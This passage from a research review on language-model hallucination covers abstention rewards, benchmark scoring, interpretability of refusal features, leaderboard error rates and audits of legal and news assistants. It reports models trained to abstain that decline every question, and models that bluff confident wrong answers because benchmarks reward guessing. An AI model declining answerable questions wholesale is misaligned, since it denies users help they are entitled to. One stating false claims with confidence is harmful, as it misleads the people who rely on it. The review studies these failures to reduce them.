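| +0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Other groups have found the balance harder to achieve. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a range of rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B's error rate fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41% of questions. With the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. The method also failed on open-ended questions, because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had too few examples to reinforce.

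*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can end up abstaining on every question. Early in training, the model responds to many questions with only false answers and abstentions, so training repeatedly favours abstention before the model has found the correct answers it could give. Once it only abstains on a question, all its responses get the same score, and it learns nothing more from that question.

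Developers can counteract this by limiting how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model could earn the maximum reward by never answering. But the training also penalises large departures from the original model, which answered nearly everything. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It still answered about 27% of all questions wrongly.

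### What the leading benchmarks reward

These experiments show what happens when developers train a model to maximise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers across the field create a similar pressure by using benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. To see what earns a high score, they examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 and the ten benchmarks behind them. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, repairs to real software and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

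Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a response containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues add that automated graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

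The survey is small and covers only headline scores. One of the leaderboards is part of a much larger collection that includes a social bias test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Abstaining is hardly relevant to some tasks, such as writing a summary without commas. Still, specialised hallucination tests have had trouble attracting attention, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them will help while the main scores reward guessing.

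The survey doesn't measure how strongly leaderboards influence developers. Experiments have firmly established that rewards affect a model's behavior, but the claim that public benchmarks cause hallucination to persist in commercial systems rests on an inference about how companies make decisions.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows what a company could lose by reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short, obscure facts:

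| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than the other model but made nearly four times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it shows that accuracy can be a very misleading measure of reliability.

### Telling the model what an error costs

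Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rules in each test question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and an error 0. If errors carry no penalty, the question would include an instruction to make a best guess. A model could then guess on tests that reward guessing without having to guess everywhere else.

A sentence in the prompt telling GPT-5-mini to guess made it answer far more often. It abstained on only 1.5% of SimpleQA questions, while its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its accuracy was then slightly higher than o4-mini's, which was 20.2% under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini got only about one in ten of the additional questions right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible.

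In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would reward developers for reducing hallucination. They used four leading models of the time and a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. This can catch hallucinations because a model that invents a date, for example, is likely to invent a different one the second time.

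The table shows the average score per question before and after adding the check. "Hidden" means that the question didn't mention the scoring.

| | Accuracy, scoring hidden | Penalty of 1, scoring hidden | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
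| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring measured ordinary accuracy and the question didn't state it, the check lowered every model's score, even though it greatly reduced errors. Gemini's error rate, for example, fell from about 28% to about 9%. A company competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out. When the question stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score.

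Part of that reversal comes from a change in the check. When errors carried no penalty and the question told the model to guess, the check responded to a disagreement between the two answers by picking the better one instead of abstaining. The gain in accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little when the model can guess, not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy. When errors were penalised, all four models gained from the check even when the scoring was hidden, so the penalty alone was enough to favour it.

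Stating the penalty alone changed how the models answered, with no further training. Without the check, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still gave too many answers that were likely to be wrong. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

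### How far incentives can reduce errors

Wei and colleagues' model had an error rate of 63% or 20%, depending on the reward it received in training for saying "I don't know". The architecture, pretraining data and training questions were the same in both cases, so a large part of the model's hallucination resulted from a choice its developers could reverse. This counts against the claim that language models will always hallucinate, and it is consistent with the statistical theorems, which allow a model to avoid falsehoods by abstaining.

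But none of these experiments brought hallucination close to zero in a useful model. Wei and colleagues' better version answered only about half the questions, and about 40% of those answers were wrong. Its reward may partly explain the errors. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering increases the expected reward whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so even a model with perfect confidence estimates would still give some doubtful answers.

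Harsher penalties would lower that limit. If a model knew its exact chance of being right and answered only above the break-even point, a penalty of *L* would keep the average share of wrong answers to no more than 1/(1 + *L*). That is half for a penalty of 1 and a tenth for a penalty of 9. A limit of one error in 10,000 answers would require a penalty of 9,999. A model held to that limit would be useful only if it were almost certain about most of what people ask, and that certainty depends on its knowledge and its access to sources, not on the scoring.

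Users also rarely say how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use, where a model has to infer the stakes. Their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and don't distinguish a slightly wrong date from a dangerous instruction. Kalai and colleagues concede that a biography would count as an error whether it had one false detail or many.

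Incentives are also limited by how well a model can estimate its own reliability. The four models that answered too often under heavy penalties may have been poor at estimating which of their answers were likely to be wrong, or they may have estimated this well but not been trained to act on it. In the second case, better rewards could reduce their errors considerably without any gain in knowledge. Test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

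## Studies of what happens inside the network

A model's internal activity may show whether the model had any sign that its answer would be wrong, which test scores can't show. Researchers can record that activity while the model processes a question, change it, and see whether the answer changes.

### How researchers read and alter a network

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 2,560 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Attention heads add information from other tokens to the hidden state, and simple units called neurons add the results of their own calculations. The model converts the last token's final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

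A probe is the simplest way to read a hidden state. Researchers collect hidden states from many questions, label each one by whether the model answered correctly, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label. They often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

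A probe may only be picking up clues in the question, such as a recent date. To check for this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only the question. At predicting whether a model would refuse or answer wrongly, the probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. At predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe added at most 3 points.

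Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed reading of a hidden state. These separate networks break it down into a few active patterns, called features, out of many thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers change it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with the same questions about invented ones, such as the novel *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged Qwen3-4B's hidden states over 64 questions of each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction that they could add to the hidden state of any new question:

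new hidden state = old hidden state + *m* × direction

In the middle layers, this technique, called steering, made the model abstain more often when *m* was positive and less often when it was negative. Random directions had no such effect.

### Why Claude declines, and when it doesn't

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used related methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced the neurons, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. Because the copy is only approximate, they tested their explanations by changing the features in Claude itself.

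In one test, the researchers used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive in a summary for general readers. Unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball" to a question about his sport.

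Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or weakened the "known" features on four prompts:

| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes gives words such as "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Hallucinates |
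| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a famous paper he didn't write | Weakened | Eventually declines |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his familiar name weakly activated the "known" features even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. These features suppressed the refusal, so the model hallucinated an answer, guessing a well-known paper from his field.

Four prompts can show that this happens, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by far more than the features normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They believe they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

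### Familiar and unfamiliar names in open models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and reproduced the finding in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one class.

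The best features worked across all four types of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features in the middle layers separated the two kinds of name most clearly, before the model had begun to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues tested these features on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and preventing the model from producing that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

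The features also changed how the models retrieved facts. Certain attention heads retrieve information associated with a name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

The autoencoders were trained on Gemma's base model, but the features they identified controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have used an existing recognition mechanism. The evidence for Claude is less direct, because Lindsey and colleagues removed the chat format from the finished model rather than testing the model as it was before post-training.

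### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions a model always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered falsely. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the key words of its answer, then trained a probe that had to rely on as few neurons as possible.

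The probe needed between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000. The table gives its accuracy on new answers and, in brackets, the accuracy of a probe that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
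| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things. But a probe that is right 70–84% of the time on trivia would still miss many hallucinations or flag many correct answers.

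Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As they raised the factor, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading document, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The trend wasn't steady in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result.

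Gao and colleagues trained the probes on the chat versions of the models, but the probes also predicted hallucinations in all six base models. Fine-tuning had changed the selected neurons less than most others.

Researchers at Trakya University and Great Ormond Street Hospital repeated part of this work on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). Small sets of neurons again predicted hallucinations, with an AUROC from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But the particular neurons were not special. Of the 22 selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, and none was selected for all three sets of questions.

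Switching off the selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues graded refusals as incorrect, so the drops could reflect more false statements or more refusals.

### One mechanism or several?

The studies of Claude, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 probably describe closely related mechanisms. In all of these models, a signal that a name is familiar or unfamiliar affects whether the model declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues think their results confirm those of Ferrando and colleagues.

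The connection to the Tsinghua neurons is looser. Ferrando and colleagues measured activity as the model read the name in the question, whereas Gao and colleagues measured it while the model was answering. The neurons could be part of a later stage of the same process, or of a separate tendency to comply whether or not the name is familiar.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores of a model's most likely opening for an answer, such as "The answer is", and its most likely opening for an abstention, just before it produced its first word. They looked for the attention heads and banks of neurons that changed the difference between the two scores. In ten models from five families, these made up between 2% and 12% of the components. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. The later ones were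 often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones, so the models still leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions.

This resembles the Karpathy case, in which features that favoured answering also outweighed the "can't answer" features. But Claude declines by default unless recognition suppresses that response, whereas here the push to answer builds up first. Kazei found an even clearer difference from Claude in Qwen3-1.7B, which showed no sign of refusing by default. Of the 549 questions it failed to answer correctly, it refused only 147, all about events after its training data ended, and attempted the rest. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which response is the default.

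Similar results from steering don't prove that two models share a mechanism. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B by three different methods. They pointed 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the hidden state along any of them had nearly the same effect. Almost all the model's wrong answers now began like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without steering, worked equally well. These directions controlled how a response began more than whether the model treated the fact as missing.

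Itai and colleagues computed separate abstention directions for questions about invented things, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-4B along one of them also changed how often it abstained on the other two kinds. Part of what researchers identify as a model's signal for "I don't know" may therefore be a general tendency to decline.

### Deep roots or a remedy?

Gao and colleagues found their hallucination-related neurons in base models too, and interpret this as evidence that hallucination originates in pretraining. This fits the statistical lower bound for base models. Fine-tuning barely changed the neurons, which could also suggest that hallucination is hard to remove, but this result covers only ordinary fine-tuning, not training aimed at hallucination. If many other neurons carry the same signal, as Cavus and colleagues found, a model's behaviour could also change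 while the selected neurons stayed the same.

Base models also contain features, formed during pretraining, that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A model can use these features to abstain from answering, and they are a rough substitute for the complete list of answered questions that lets an algorithm avoid the statistical bound. Tracing hallucination to pretraining therefore helps explain where it comes from, but is not evidence about whether it is permanent.

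These signals are harder to use well than to find. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour abstaining, the models wrongly leaned towards answering on 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but towards abstaining on 42% of answerable ones, up from 32%. A small separate network that read the components without altering them did better. It decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models' internal activity therefore contained useful information about when to abstain that they weren't fully using. This result concerns only whether a question had an answer, not whether the model's answer would be right.

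Developers can also use probes to provide rewards in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to retract or correct its own claims and uses probes to judge how well it does this. When the system chose the best of 32 samples, hallucinations fell by 58%. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the model hallucinating less in the first place, while 13 came from the corrections themselves and 35 from inserting them into the text while the model was still writing.

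Some hallucinations are hard for a probe to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so the model produces the false answer much as it would a true one. It has no such association to draw on when it gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person.

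To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's prediction by more than it typically did for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. In Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods found unassociated errors fairly reliably, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. When trained to decline, the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

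Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users may be more likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it says is true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also finds that the internal signal depends on what a model has learned. When the model has the relevant knowledge, the signal comes mainly from the link between question and answer; otherwise it comes mainly from patterns in the answer itself.

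A signal of familiarity is therefore most useful for rarely mentioned facts, such as strangers' birthdays, and much less useful when the model has learned a strong but false association. To catch errors of the second kind, a model would probably need to check its answer against an outside source, even when its internal activity shows no sign of a mistake.

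## Error rates measured across labs and over time

Most of the experiments on training and the studies of internal activity used small open models. Companies and researchers use benchmarks and audits to measure how often the leading commercial models give false answers and whether those models are improving. The results are hard to compare because the tests differ in their questions, whether the model may search the web, and how they calculate error rates.

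### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark for factual recall in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Models must answer without search tools or documents. A second language model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

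The benchmark has two summary figures besides accuracy. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it works like a penalty of one point per error, with abstentions scoring zero. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. It is not the share of all questions that the model got wrong, which is the error rate. To get the error rate, multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

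error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% in the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September. The hallucination rate is a share of the 32.8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all the questions (72.6% of 32.8%).

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it still gives 12 wrong answers.

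### The best results of late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set, so the company warns against comparing scores across versions.

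Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), leads the new version at its highest reasoning setting. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67. The difference between the two is the error rate, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. These are the figures in the example above, so its hallucination rate is about 57%.

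Artificial Analysis lists two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4% at the settings that give the best results. Since the error rate can't be higher than the hallucination rate, both models answer at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly.

But they also give fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2, at various settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Argon's net score at the setting in question can't be higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 65%. It must therefore abstain or answer only partially on roughly a third or more of the questions. On 100 such questions, Fable would give about 79 correct and 12 false answers, and Argon would give at most 65 correct and 4 false ones. Which assistant is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

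A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is capable, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the original question set, at 1%.

These figures don't measure how often a chatbot misleads its users, because the questions are deliberately difficult and a deployed assistant can usually look things up. But they do bear on the claim that models will always hallucinate. Fable 5.2's remaining problem on this test is telling which of its answers are wrong. If it abstained on the 12% of questions it now gets wrong, it would make no errors and still answer 79% of all the questions correctly.

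### Successive models from the same lab

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder, a news site, listed hallucination rates of 64% for xAI's Grok 4, 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro had the same rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it answered considerably more questions correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) tested both on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google DeepMind and Google Research built to correct the wrong labels, topical bias and repetition in OpenAI's SimpleQA. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. If both models had also given wrong answers, rather than declining to answer, in 88% of their failures on this test, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced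 the share of all questions answered wrongly from 40% to about 25%.

A year later, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 4%. The question set had changed, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88%. Google's models had evidently begun to abstain from answering some questions.

OpenAI's models also improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Astra failed on fewer questions and answered wrongly in a smaller share of those failures, so its error rate must have been more than two fifths lower than Sol's.

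Progress has not been steady, though. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which describes the models' safety tests at release, shows an earlier rise in hallucinations on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, while its successor o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

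Anthropic's models changed in the same way in the summer of 2026. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose 7 points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, and the hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The error rate probably rose as well. For example, if Opus 4.8 answered half of the questions correctly, its error rate was 18% and Opus 5's was 21.5%.

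This table follows the Fable models in more detail. Its error rates and last column are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates. The accuracy for Fable 5 at launch is also calculated.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as listed at launch (June 2026) | 61% | 21% | 17% | 55% |
| Fable 5, as listed in September | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
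| Fable 5.1 (September) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Fable 5.2, version 1.1 (November) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, correct and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed the same. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Fable 5.2 had half the error rate of Fable 5.1, but it was tested on a different question set, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown. Easier questions probably don't explain the improvement, because Fable 5.2's question set is harder for most models.

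The first two rows describe the same model. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% and a net score of 40 for Fable 5 at launch. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade the answers, which it says raised scores slightly, and by September Fable 5's hallucination rate was 63.6%. The new graders are the most likely cause. The model's error rate hardly changed, but more of its responses counted as correct, so its errors were divided by a smaller number of failures. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would think Fable 5 had become much less reliable over the summer.

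The new graders also affect the top scores. The best net score on the original questions rose from 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 40 for Fable 5 in June and 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September. But Fable 5 scored about 43 on the September list, so only about one point of the apparent four-point gain since June remains when both scores come from that list.

### What the rankings now reward

Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". At least one prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has since begun to give such credit. The index combines nine tests, and one of them, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the score. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those percentage points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate accounts for the other 5.

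If a model has an accuracy of 30% and a hallucination rate of 50%, another guess raises its score on the index only if that guess is more than about 53% likely to be right. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train such a model to abstain when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

At the top of the ranking, the formula can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. If the model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions correctly answered one of the questions it used to decline, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise. Its score would not fall if the new correct answer replaced a wrong one. The net score doesn't have this defect.

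The index still rewards guessing in part. Another 10% of it comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that still scores only whether an answer is correct.

### Search, conversation and consistency

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has separate parts for answering from memory, answering with a search engine, and answering questions about images. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, and that no model reached 70%. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search part and 35% lower on the memory part. Models generally scored lowest on the image questions.

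FACTS reports accuracy, so the 31.2% missing from a score of 68.8% can include abstentions and incomplete answers as well as hallucinations. The larger improvement with search is more informative, since the statistical lower bound doesn't apply to facts that a model can look up.

Search doesn't remove the problem. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about court cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims. Even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and it checks whether the cited source supports each claim. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the figure is not an error rate in the sense used here, but it does show that a model can misreport a source it has access to.

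*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests models on questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions derive from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question.

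The second figure can matter more to users, because someone who gets a correct answer once may reasonably expect the same answer tomorrow. If errors were purely random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer correctly on all five attempts only 86% of the time. But Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers on this exam to visual perception, such as misreading a picture, so most of the failures are not hallucinated facts.

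### One person's biography

Martin Monperrus, a professor of software engineering in Stockholm, tested models on his own biography, because few people other than its subject can check an obscure biography completely. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" through a programming interface rather than a chat website, and counted the false statements himself. The abstract mentions 29 models, but the full ranking has 33 entries.

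Thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made no false statements. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Grok 4 made nine, including that Monperrus had won a prestigious European research grant and that he was interested in photography. Several models gave the wrong year for his doctorate. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true but regards as a different kind of failure.

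This case resembles the example of a stranger's birthday in the statistical theorems, since he is not famous and much of his life appears in few documents. The results therefore contradict the idea that a language model must invent facts whenever it is asked about an obscure person. Monperrus concludes that zero hallucination "is achievable".

A single answer to one prompt gives almost no information about a model's error rate. A model that makes errors in half of all such biographies would have an even chance of writing this one without any. Newer models also didn't always make fewer errors. GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Grok 4 made more than twice as many as Grok 3, and Gemini 3 Pro made four, compared with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

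The biographies also differed in length, which complicates the comparison. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, contained ten or more errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, which contained none. A model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong, so counting errors per answer favours short answers. Counting errors per claim would correct for length, but Monperrus doesn't do this.

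### Audits of legal and news tools

Audits of AI products come closer to what users experience than benchmarks do, because benchmarks test the model without the search engine, document collection and instructions that developers add to their products.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an early audit by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools retrieve legal documents before they answer, and some of their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinated citations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. On just over 200 legal questions, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but still hallucinated far too often for lawyers to rely on their answers without checking them.

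Those figures describe products from early 2024. The models inside such tools have been replaced several times since, so the figures can't show how the same companies' tools perform now. They are still evidence against the promise that attaching a database to a model is enough to prevent hallucination.

In the largest audit of general assistants, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events and judged the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), working with the BBC, found in 2025 that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to a summary by the data site Voronoi.

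The broadcasters' report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found at least one significant problem of any kind in 45% of answers. That figure is often quoted as a hallucination rate, but it includes sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, which were the most common kind and affected 31% of answers. The closest figure to an error rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

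One in five is still a high rate for assistants that can search the web. But news is unusually difficult, because the facts change after a model's training ends and an old article can look like a current one. A model that names a former minister as the current one may be accurately repeating a source that was correct last year.

Voronoi compares the EBU's result with the AA-Omniscience figures of December 2025 and wrongly presents the latter as what users encounter in real deployments. AA-Omniscience excludes the search tools that the news assistants depend on. A product could do much better than its model does on that test because it finds the answer, or it could fail in ways the test does not cover because it misreads what it finds.

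### Fabricated citations and the missing denominator

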